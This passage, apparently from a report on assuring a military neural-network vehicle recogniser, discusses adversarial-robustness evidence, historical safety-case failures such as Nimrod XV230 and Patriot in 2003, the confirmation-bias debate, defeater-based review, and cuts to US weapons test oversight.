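This lets the recogniser's testers score their own attack program. They measure *m* with random noise, which requires no skill in devising attacks, then run the program on the noisy copies and allow it any change up to the calculated distance. At least half of the copies must have a failure within that distance. If the program finds failures for only 10% of the copies, it has found at most one in five of the failures that must exist, and a clean result from the same program on patches deserves little trust. The check is fair because, in tests on five networks, Ford and colleagues' own attack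 found failures at distances close to the theoretical limit.

Random noise can also expose some false defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only masked the gradient, including the one that randomly resized and padded each image, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. The defences' developers could have found the problem with this test before anyone designed an adaptive attack.

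### Where the noise result stops

The 0.23 is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, so the calculation can show that failures are near but not that they are far away. For one of Ford and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a panda, assuming a flat boundary put a particular wrong answer at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that answer found it at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong answer succeeded at 0.024. A network that does well in noise may still have failures very close by.

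The theorem also applies only to the noisy copies. For the original photograph, the figure of 0.23 is exact only if the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues found that this prediction was close for most photographs but not for a network that classified handwritten digits. After hardening, that network resisted small changes to clean images, but its accuracy in noise was 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network.

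The theorem's most serious limit for the recogniser is distance. A patch changes a few pixels a great deal. If it covers 500 pixels and alters each colour value by half the full range, the patched image lies about 19 from the original, more than 80 times the 0.23 in the example. The nearby failures that the theorem guarantees may require faint changes across the whole picture, which nobody can make by painting a tank. Results in noise therefore neither support nor refute the claim about patches.

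Ford and colleagues also assume that adding noise doesn't change the correct answer, which stops making sense once the noise is so heavy that a person could no longer find the vehicle. Their noise is Gaussian, unlike fog or netting. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) extends the inequality to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others and to other distance measures, but the noise must still be Gaussian.

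Even a perfect record on ordinary scenes would not make the adversarial claim true. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes results that apply even to classifiers with no ordinary errors. These results depend on how far an attacker must move examples of one class to make them look like examples of the other. If the permitted changes can make a tank and a lorry produce the same picture, any classifier will get one of them wrong.

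### Writing each assumption as a sideclaim

A sideclaim is the natural place for an assumption that one leg makes about the other. Bloomfield and Rushby note that, logically, a sideclaim could be an ordinary premise. They separate it because conditions such as scope, independence and completeness are often the main source of remaining doubt, and people examine them more carefully when they stand alone. Each sideclaim then needs evidence like any other claim:

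| Hidden premise | Sideclaim | Its own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chooses the inputs | The failure rate stays below 1 in 1,000 wherever the enemy parks its vehicles | Trials in which an opposing team picks the places and times, with a separate result for the worst of them |
| The attack images stand for all vehicles | The team drew them at random from the statistical scenes and discarded none | The sampling record, including every vehicle that the network missed without a patch |
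| Attacks are too rare to swamp the detector | The operator clears every alarm at the stated share of attacked scenes | A timed trial at that alarm rate |
| The operator is free to help | One crew can review marks and alarms at the same time | One trial with both workloads and unannounced attacks |
| Both legs describe the same system | Both teams tested the version that will fly | Matching fingerprints for the network, threshold and image processing |

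The rule to enforce is that neither leg may use the other's conclusion as evidence, and all the evidence in the last column meets it. To check this, the programme office can draw an arrow from each claim to whatever supports it and follow the arrows. If they lead back to the starting claim, at least one link in the loop needs evidence from outside the loop. Stark's proof rule similarly requires at least one condition in every possible loop to hold in every run of the program.

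Standard practice gives limited help with claims in one leg that assume the other holds. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from the SCSC, a club of safety engineers, says there is little advice on how to structure a single argument covering both safety and security, and offers a framework for one.

Some sideclaims will turn out to be false as written, but the evidence can supply better ones. Nobody can show that attacks will be rare, because the enemy decides how often to attack. The timed trial can measure how many alarms an operator clears, though. If that number is 200 a day, then with the detector and the 10,000 daily scenes described earlier, the operator keeps up until about 1.1% of scenes contain an attack. The programme office can write that figure into the claim. If the detector then raises more than 200 alarms in a day, the crew will know that the claim no longer holds.

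## How earlier safety cases failed

Reviewers of real aircraft and weapons have missed hidden premises like those in the recogniser's assurance case. In 2006 fire destroyed a British reconnaissance aircraft whose safety case relied on fire protection the aircraft did not have. In 2003 an American air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, partly because each of its safeguards depended on the others. The protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station is a useful comparison because regulators accepted its two-legged argument.

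None of these systems contained a neural network. No enemy caused either disaster, whereas Russian jamming defeated Excalibur. The three cases are evidence about how people write, check and believe safety arguments.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The British government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

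The heat came from the cross-feed duct, a hot-air pipe that ran through a bay beside a fuel tank. According to the Review's executive summary, the fuel most likely overflowed while the aircraft was refuelling in flight, and the next most likely source was a leaking pipe coupling. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the response of BAE Systems, the manufacturer, that the cause "will never finally be determined". Haddon-Cave's criticism of the safety case holds for either source of fuel, because the safety case omitted the overflow and dismissed the leak as improbable.

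Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped to write it and that very few people there knew it existed.

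BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately concealed the number of unresolved hazards from its customer. The project team then rated the outstanding risks itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

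The safety case also contained plain errors of fact. The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, lists several of them:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft | Who was well placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither | Anyone who had worked in the bay |
| The cross-feed duct carried hot air only during engine start | It routinely did so throughout the flight, to supply an air-conditioning unit | Aircrew |
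| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover every part | Maintenance crews |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 | Maintenance crews, and anyone who read the leak records |
| No mention of fuel escaping from a valve just ahead of the bay | Fuel had already escaped there during refuelling and run back along the fuselage | Crews and engineers who had dealt with earlier spills |

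Simple arithmetic would have shown that the leak figure was wrong. At one leak per million flying hours, a fleet with 30 leaks a year would have to fly 30 million hours a year, which would take more than 3,400 aircraft flying continuously. Even if the figure applied to each coupling and every aircraft had a hundred couplings, the fleet would still need 34 aircraft flying continuously.

Each error also made the others less likely to be questioned. A fatal fire needed escaping fuel, a hot surface and nothing to put the fire out, and the safety case was falsely reassuring about all three. Someone who doubted the leak figure could still trust the fire suppression system. The UK government manual similarly notes that belief in that system could discourage further thought about the fire hazard.

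### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread belief among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork confirming what they already believed. This belief works like an unwritten statistical leg, with the fleet's flying record as its evidence.

That evidence was weaker than it looked. Suppose the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind. At 95% confidence, that record would show only that such fires happen less than once in 100,000 hours. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, the record would be consistent with losing an aircraft every ten years.

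Many of those hours also predated changes to the aircraft and its use. The manufacturer fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969, added the air-conditioning unit that drew on it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Royal Air Force used the fleet more heavily from the late 1990s, including over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Flights before 1989 therefore gave little evidence about the risk of spilling fuel near a hot pipe during refuelling. The record also included accidents. The manual mentions three earlier Nimrod losses, including one in which the crew ditched after a fire they could not suppress.

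Newer warnings did not change the belief either. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The leak records could have been another warning, but nobody was monitoring the trend in leaks, according to *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of the Review about the years of budget cuts from 1998.

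### The adviser who did not read the reports

QinetiQ was supposed to be a check on all this. According to the Review, QinetiQ never clarified what that role involved, sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports. The project team did not read the reports carefully and did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

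QinetiQ was a separate company, but it based its approval on the same presentation that had misled the customer. If BAE Systems' account was wrong, both the project team and QinetiQ would be wrong too. Treated as two legs of an argument, their opinions were open to almost all the same doubts, so the second added almost nothing to confidence in the first.

An assurance case for the recogniser could go wrong in the same ways. It might contain a false claim that the aircraft sends uncompressed video, or leave "vehicles under netting" on the hazard list with only a note that further work is needed. Everyone might still believe the recogniser was safe because it had done well in earlier exercises. Camera operators and maintenance crews would be most likely to notice the errors, as they were for the Nimrod.

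The Nimrod case provides no evidence about how often neural networks fail or how good an attack search has to be. It also involved faults that people could see. A mechanic could open the bay and find no fire extinguisher, but nobody can inspect a neural network and see that it has never learned to recognise a tank under a tree. If reviewers missed visible faults, they will probably find gaps in what a network has learned harder to spot.

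Component tests might not have saved the Nimrod. According to the manual, it was at least as likely as not that nothing on XV230 had failed. The valve released fuel as designed and the duct ran hot as designed, and seeing the danger required considering the two together. Similarly, testing a recogniser on patched vehicles and in fog separately might not reveal how it handles a patched vehicle in fog.

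### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

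The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, so it published only a summary. It warned that the data were often too thin to establish the exact causes. It did not review a written safety case, but we can reconstruct from its findings what people were relying on when they let Patriot fire.

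Patriot's software uses rules about how an object on its radar is flying to classify it as a type of threat. In one incident it classified a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and in the other as a ballistic missile. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the British aircraft, a Tornado, found that the rules for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered the many types available around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. A Tornado descending towards its base could satisfy them.

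Patriot also uses identification friend or foe, which should have protected a friendly aircraft that matched a rule. A ground station sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. But a friendly aircraft can fail to reply if its equipment is broken. The British inquiry thought it likely that the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the encrypted military version of the system, had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

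The crew were the next safeguard, but Patriot ran largely automatically and crews were trained to trust its software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot's designers had in mind, which would leave no time for discussion. It also meant that the crew's judgement was seldom independent of the software's. If a crew accepts whatever the software shows, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong classification is still 1 in 1,000 after the crew's check.

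Other radars and command posts might have corrected the mistake. The panel found that the US military was a long way from having air-defence systems that routinely share and compare data, although people tend to assume they do. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked some of its communications equipment and was working largely alone.

The reasoning was circular. The software's rules could be broad if identification was reliable, weak identification mattered less if crews were sceptical, and crews could trust the software if its rules were sound. As with the recogniser's two legs, each step looked reasonable to someone who assumed the others held.

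### A low failure rate and two lost aircraft

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot wrongly fired on two of them. If each sortie counts as a trial, the failure rate was 1 in 20,500, far lower than the 1 in 1,000 claimed for the recogniser. A random sample of 4,603 of those sorties would have had an 80% chance of containing no wrongful engagement.

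But Patriot's 11 targets in these engagements were nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% were friendly. Both figures describe the same events. The first is tiny and the second is large because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles engaged successfully | 8 of 9, and probably 9 |
| Friendly sorties wrongly fired on | 2 of 41,000 (0.005%) |
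| Friendly aircraft as a share of these targets | 2 of 11 (18%) |

A system that just met the recogniser's limit would have misclassified about 41 of the 41,000 sorties. For a 95% chance of firing on none of them, its error rate would have to be below about 1 in 800,000, and testers would need about 2.4 million clean trials to show this with 95% confidence. No test programme is likely to achieve that, so any claim that the system would fire on none has to rest on other safeguards. The Defense Science Board recommended several, including a working identification system, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of radar data and more control for the operators.

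The people who planned the exercises or read the reports on them could have seen the weakness of Mode IV. Planners could also have worked out the ratio of friendly to enemy objects before the war, since they knew roughly how many sorties their own side would fly. For the recogniser, the equivalent ratio is the number of lorries, buses and tractors the aircraft will pass over for every tank.

Patriot differs considerably from AI systems. People wrote its classification rules, so an engineer could find and tighten the one that a Tornado had matched, but a neural network has no such rule to find. The errors in 2003 were also accidental, so we can't tell from them how the system would have performed against an enemy trying to make it fire on friendly aircraft. Two incidents are also too few to tell how much each weakness contributed.

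### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, on the English coast, began generating electricity in 1995. Its primary protection system uses computers to shut the reactor down if measurements such as temperature or pressure leave their safe range. A secondary system, which runs no software, can also shut it down after many kinds of fault.

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the regulator at the time, expected two legs in the argument for the primary system's software. The first, excellence of production, was evidence that the developers had worked to demanding standards, checked each stage and controlled changes. The second was an examination of the finished product by people outside the development team, who analysed the code with mathematical tools, compared the program installed in the computers with the source code, and ran it under simulated reactor conditions.

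By most accounts, the designers first wanted to claim that the software would fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but the figure accepted after assessment was 1 in 1,000. The weaker claim was tolerable because the reactor also had a secondary system, so its safety did not depend on the software alone. Supporting the original figure would also have required ten times as many failure-free trials.

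Critics questioned whether a program of that size could be checked thoroughly, and argued for something much smaller and simpler. They also disputed whether extensive analysis after the code was written could make up for its complexity. There is no agreed way to turn evidence of good engineering practice into a failure rate, so the leg based on that evidence could support the claim of 1 in 1,000 only through the assessors' judgement. Both legs also relied on the engineers' account of what the reactor needed, so both could have missed a dangerous condition that the account left out.

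Years of operation cannot settle the dispute. Suppose the protection system has faced two genuine demands a year since 1995 and responded correctly every time. Those roughly 62 successes would show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails on fewer than about 5% of demands. That limit is nearly 50 times the failure rate in the accepted claim.

Very little of the second leg would work for the recogniser, which has no written specification for analysts to check it against. Its assurance case also lacks an equivalent of the secondary system. A military programme could copy how the assessors and designers handled the number. The assessors allowed a weaker claim when the evidence did not support the stronger one, and the designers had a separate system that made the weaker claim acceptable. For the recogniser, that system could be a second sensor that confirms each mark.

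### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-version software experiment with John Knight, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term to mean an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection is that people whose job is to write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports a conclusion they already hold and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she adds that it is always possible to argue that a system is safe, and that there is almost no evidence that safety cases are effective.

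The formula for a failed attack search shows how much the bias weakens a safety case. Here *w* is the probability a reader gives to the system being unsafe before reading the case, and *f* is the chance that the authors would have found and reported a fatal flaw if there was one. If *w* is 20% and *f* is 60%, a case that reports no such flaw lowers the reader's doubt to about 9%. If the authors would have argued for safety whatever they found, *f* is zero and the doubt stays at 20%, however long the document is.

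Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, written to argue that a platform was safe instead of to find what might make it unsafe. He was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree of boxes in which the top box states that the system is safe and every box below is there to support it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument, and refers to research suggesting that a case free of confirmation bias may be impossible to write.

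Critics also say that safety cases take up time that engineers could spend making the system safer. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it, and gives the Nimrod as an example. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also lists after-the-fact assurance among Leveson's concerns. When the design is already final, a writer who finds a serious problem has few options. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose article the UK government manual summarises, called the usual result an "apologetic safety case", which admits that a part doesn't quite work and then explains why that is acceptable.

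Others had made the same complaint before Haddon-Cave. Some years before the Nimrod's loss, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that outside consultants wrote too many of them, and that auditors checked the paperwork but not what happened in practice.

### What defenders say

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", making them shorter, writing them in-house and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major part in the work. He later called them "invaluable" when used properly, in his 2017 speech. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid proposed arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and listing where more work was needed.

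Renaming the safety case would probably not have saved Nimrod XV230 by itself. The case already listed many hazards, including the one that mattered, so the people who wrote it had been asked to consider how the aircraft might be unsafe. The project team rated that hazard "Tolerable" anyway. Involving the maintainers looks more promising, because they knew facts that contradicted the document.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, also from York, defend the method with more reservations in *Safety Cases*. They argue that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern and that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. But they point out that hardly any safety activities have good evidence behind them, because their effects are hard to measure. They think the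 useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances.

The main alternative to a safety case is prescriptive regulation, in which an authority sets the tests and design features and the developer shows that it has complied. In February 2014 engineers debated the two approaches on the System Safety Mailing List, in the thread *NYTimes*. Leveson argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias. One practitioner agreed that the bias was a natural human failing, but therefore expected it under every kind of regulation. On a three-year rail project with 50 staff, this practitioner had found the safety case a clean way to communicate with the authority and make sure that nothing had been forgotten.

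In the same thread, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why the bias, if it is such a problem, does not affect the civil aviation engineers who certify designs on the regulator's behalf. In a separate discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), Ladkin questioned whether critics were using the term correctly and noted that a flawed safety argument does not show that the system is unsafe.

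Leveson's distinction has some force, because whether the testers ran all 4,603 scenes has a definite answer, while asking whether an argument is convincing invites the reader to go along with the writer. But someone still has to judge whether the required process suits the system. In a field with decades of accidents to learn from, such as civil aviation, the authority can write that judgement into the rules. Rules for recognising vehicles with a neural network have no such history behind them, and a list of required attack methods can miss the one that works. Requiring compliance gives the developer fewer opportunities to introduce bias, but whoever wrote the list can still introduce it.

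Ladkin's last point also applies to the recogniser. Showing that its two legs assume each other removes the reason for believing the claim, but it doesn't prove that the claim is false. The recogniser might be excellent, but a commander deciding whether to rely on it would still lack grounds for doing so.

Habli and colleagues outline a study that could test these views. Researchers would compare airborne software approved using a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log or the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. They would first assess whether each approach improved engineers' understanding of how the software could contribute to accidents, and then count the safety events that the software caused over five years. Habli and colleagues expect a structured argument to help little with familiar braking software and more with a novel autonomous taxiing system. If they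 are right, safety cases would be most useful for AI systems. They concede that the study would be expensive and recommend starting with observations of single projects, which would be more practical.

### The cases that nobody investigates

Most of what is publicly known about bad safety cases comes from inquiries into accidents. Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, spent two years examining the Nimrod's safety case after 14 people died, and Cullen's inquiry followed a train crash. Safety cases don't get this scrutiny when there is no accident. Inquiries may therefore have missed safety cases that were just as bad as the Nimrod's, as well as ones that prevented an accident by leading engineers to fix a fault.

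This makes it hard to tell whether good safety cases prevent accidents. Suppose that inquiries have looked into 19 accidents and found a poor safety case behind ten of them. Two very different situations among 1,000 systems could produce that result:

| | Systems with a poor case | Systems with a sound case | Accident risk, poor case | Accident risk, sound case | Accidents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
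| The quality of the case matters | 100 | 900 | 10% | 1% | 10 and 9 |
| The quality of the case makes no difference | 526 | 474 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 10 and 9 |

In the first situation, a poor safety case is associated with ten times the risk. In the second, it is irrelevant, and poor cases turn up in accident reports only because they are common. More inquiries of the same kind would not show which situation is the real one. Hindsight adds to the problem, because an investigator who knows that a duct caused a fire will read an entry about that duct much more critically than someone with hundreds of entries to get through.

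In the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. The actual safety case listed the hazard, the facts that contradicted its rating were available at the time, and a correct rating would have given the Royal Air Force a reason to act. His judgement concerns only this aircraft and doesn't depend on how many other safety cases were poor.

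To learn how common poor safety cases are, someone has to read a random sample of cases for systems that have never had an accident. If the reviewers applied the accident inquiries' standard, they would find about five poor cases in a sample of 50 in the first situation and about 26 in the second.

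## What a review can catch before fielding

Reviewers of the recogniser's assurance case before fielding can't use an accident to locate its weak steps, so they need a method for finding them. They also need the programme's records, because most of the failures described so far leave no trace in the assurance case.

### How a doubt becomes a defeater

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, a reviewer begins by attaching a doubt to one part of the argument. The doubt can be as vague as a feeling that something is wrong there. Someone then investigates it, and either dismisses it or sharpens it into a defeater with a specific claim of its own. The defeater gets its own small argument and evidence, which can turn out in several ways:

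- The evidence confirms the defeater, and the developer has to change the argument or the system.
- The evidence refutes the defeater, which stays in the case as a comment for later reviewers with the same worry.
- The defeater is true, but the flaw is too small to matter, and the people responsible openly accept it as a residual doubt.

Suppose a reviewer finds it odd that none of the 500 patched images fooled the recogniser. The reviewer states the doubt as the defeater "the developer trained the network on some of these images". The test log shows two runs, which confirms the defeater, so the programme has to test the frozen network on new images.

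Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. This applies even if nobody has investigated the doubt yet, so a single reviewer can hold up the whole argument until the programme office answers.

A confirmed defeater usually leaves the claim unsupported without showing that it is false. If the 4,603 scenes turn out to be video frames from 30 flights, the evidence for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 is weak, but the recogniser may still meet the target. A defeater that directly contradicts the claim does show that it is false. For example, one small printed patch that hides a tank disproves the claim that "no permitted patch works".

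*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases (2024)* sorts defeaters by what they attack:

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example from the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A sixth patch method hides a vehicle |
| Undermining | The evidence | The random scenes are frames from a few flights |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Each leg uses the other's conclusion as a premise |

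Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because every piece of evidence can be accurate.

Developers are supposed to look for defeaters too, as a guard against confirmation bias. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), describes another safeguard, the countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. For the recogniser, a separate team would use the same files to argue that the system is unfit to field.

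The search can stop when reviewers are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby had conventional systems such as flight controls in mind, and assume near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a neural network that well. A reviewer of the recogniser will probably be left with much larger doubts than a reviewer of reactor software would accept, and the commander needs to see the list of those doubts.

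*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI, treats a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, which creates pressure to dismiss defeaters quickly. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, including the reason for dismissing it and the assumptions behind that reason. With such a record, the people who rated the Nimrod's fire hazard "Tolerable" would have had to write down why. If the reason was a fire suppression system that the bay did not have, a mechanic who read the card could have corrected it.

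### Fallacies in real safety cases

Reviewers do not have to think up every defeater from scratch, because the same mistakes recur. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found that fallacies were frequent enough to matter and followed common themes. They sorted the fallacies into a taxonomy for safety cases, so that developers could avoid them and regulators could recognise them, and then tried the taxonomy on the same three cases.

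Three cases cannot show how common fallacies are in general. Trying the taxonomy on the cases behind it is also a weak test, for the same reason that a network's score on its own training images is. But the idea is useful, and ordinary logic already has names for several errors in the recogniser's case:

| Fallacy | How it appears in the recogniser's case |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Each leg relies on the other's conclusion |
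| Argument from ignorance | Nobody found a patch that works, so there isn't one |
| Unrepresentative sample | Scenes from a few flights stand for a whole region |
| Composition | The recogniser copes with fog and with patches, so it copes with a patched vehicle in fog |
| Equivocation | "Robust" means "resisted five patch methods" in one document and "resists attack" in the next |

A list of fallacies has the same weakness as the checklist for masked gradients, because an argument can avoid every item on it and still be wrong. The list also catches only errors in reasoning. Someone who wrongly believed that the Nimrod's bay had a fire suppression system could reason from that belief without committing any fallacy.

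### How much reviewers miss

There seems to be little published evidence on what share of the flaws in a safety case a competent reviewer finds. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues) describes reviews as manual, labour-intensive and dependent on expensive experts, and suggests that software could help. *CoDefeater* (2024) is an early test of whether language models can find defeaters. It uses two assurance cases and includes an example about the battery of a small uncrewed aircraft. Models have improved so much since 2024 that a programme would have to measure for itself how well a current one performs.

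Two reviewers can estimate how many flaws a review misses by working separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 12 flaws in the recogniser's case, the other finds 10, and six flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws on the first list, so their 10 flaws are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together the reviewers have found 16, so about four are still hidden.

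The estimate is rough, and it tends to be too low because people working separately make similar mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with programmers showed. If the case contains ten more flaws that only a pilot would notice, and neither reviewer is a pilot, both lists stay the same and the estimate is still 20. Two language models trained on much the same text could share even more blind spots.

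The programme could also plant errors in a copy of the case, as engineers can plant flaws in copies of the network. If a reviewer finds six of ten planted errors and nine real ones, the same reasoning gives an estimate of about 15 real errors in all. This takes little effort and works for both human and AI reviewers, but the planted errors, like planted flaws, may be too easy to find.

AI reviewers shift the work from raising objections to settling them. A model could raise 300 objections to the recogniser's case in an hour. If an engineer needs an hour to settle each one, settling them all would take seven and a half weeks of full-time work, and under Assurance 2.0 the case remains incomplete until then. The team would have to rank the objections first and start with those that would do the most damage if true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a systematic way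 to set that order.

A model is also limited to what is in the files. Given the Nimrod's leak records, it could have found that they contradicted the claimed leak rate, but it could not have inspected the bay.

### A short review of the recogniser

The table gives one question for each way the argument has failed so far, with the record that would answer it.

| Failure | Question for the programme office | Record that answers it |
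|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence from combining the legs | Did anyone multiply the doubts about the two legs, and why? | The confidence calculation and the reasons for treating the legs as independent |
| Attacks outside the adversary bound | What can the enemy do that the bound leaves out? | The exact claim in each document, beside current intelligence on the enemy |
| Evidence only on known attack methods | Who searched, for how long, by which methods, and why did they stop? | The search log, including the lowest score that each search reached |
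| Overlap between test and hardening data | Does any test image share a flight, a vehicle or a patch program with the training data? | The source of every image, and the results of the first run |
| Each leg assuming the other | Does either leg rest on the other's conclusion, and did both test the same network? | A diagram of the claims, and file fingerprints for each test |
| A case that does not match the aircraft | What do crews and mechanics find wrong in it? | A day of interviews, with the case on the table |

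When time is short, it makes sense to compare the fingerprints first, because that takes minutes and can end the review. If the network that passed the 4,603 random scenes is not the hardened one, no version of the recogniser has both kinds of evidence, and the remaining checks can wait until the testers repeat one of the tests.

Suppose the fingerprints match and the first-run results show no failures. The reviewer then finds in the search log that the five methods are variants of one algorithm, which the testers ran for two days, so that defeater stands. The programme can search for longer with different methods, or reduce its claim to what the testers did. The claim about the bound is also in doubt, because intelligence reports describe tanks under netting and the case includes no evidence on netting. The programme can't gather that evidence in a week, so this becomes a residual doubt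 for the commander.

Reviewers should not leave the interviews until the end, even though they come last in the table, because crews are easy to ask and may reject a whole section of the case. A crew member might mention that the camera lens fogs over on descent, a condition missing from the operational profile.

The programme should already have records that answer most of these questions. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) asks writers to make claims, evidence and assumptions traceable to their sources, and to justify any difference between the conditions of the evidence and those of the claim. It accepts that a draft may contain claims without evidence, but warns that these need critical review so that they do not become self-fulfilling prophecies. If the recogniser's programme has no search log, the reviewer should treat that as a confirmed defeater, because the testers' memories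 of what they did would be a poor substitute.

No question in the table would reveal a patch that nobody has thought of. A review of records shows how hard people looked, and a reviewer who wants to know more has to commission a new search. In Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, assessors review the developer's case without rebuilding it, but may order independent analyses that produce new evidence.

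### Who reviews American weapons

DOT&E is the US office best placed to ask such questions, and it is much smaller than it was. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered it to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the office 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled. GAO published the later staffing figures and the number of programmes on the office's oversight list in June 2026:

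| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 126 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Positions in the air warfare area | 14 (May 2025) | 4 (June 2025), 6 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |
| Programmes per authorised position | 2.1 | 3.8 (with 45 positions) |

The list had included between 237 and 266 programmes in each of the previous four years. Some programmes left it for ordinary reasons, such as completing testing or being cancelled. Even with the shorter list, each position now covers nearly twice as many programmes.

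The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, the field in which Russian units defeated Excalibur. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault, but with fewer people looking, that is only weak evidence that there are none.

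DOT&E might never review the recogniser. The department increasingly buys weapons through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track meant to produce a prototype or a fielded system within five years. According to Scanlon, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. The armed services' own test organisations may still test the others seriously, but without DOT&E's independent check. Action officers worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee these programmes in some form.

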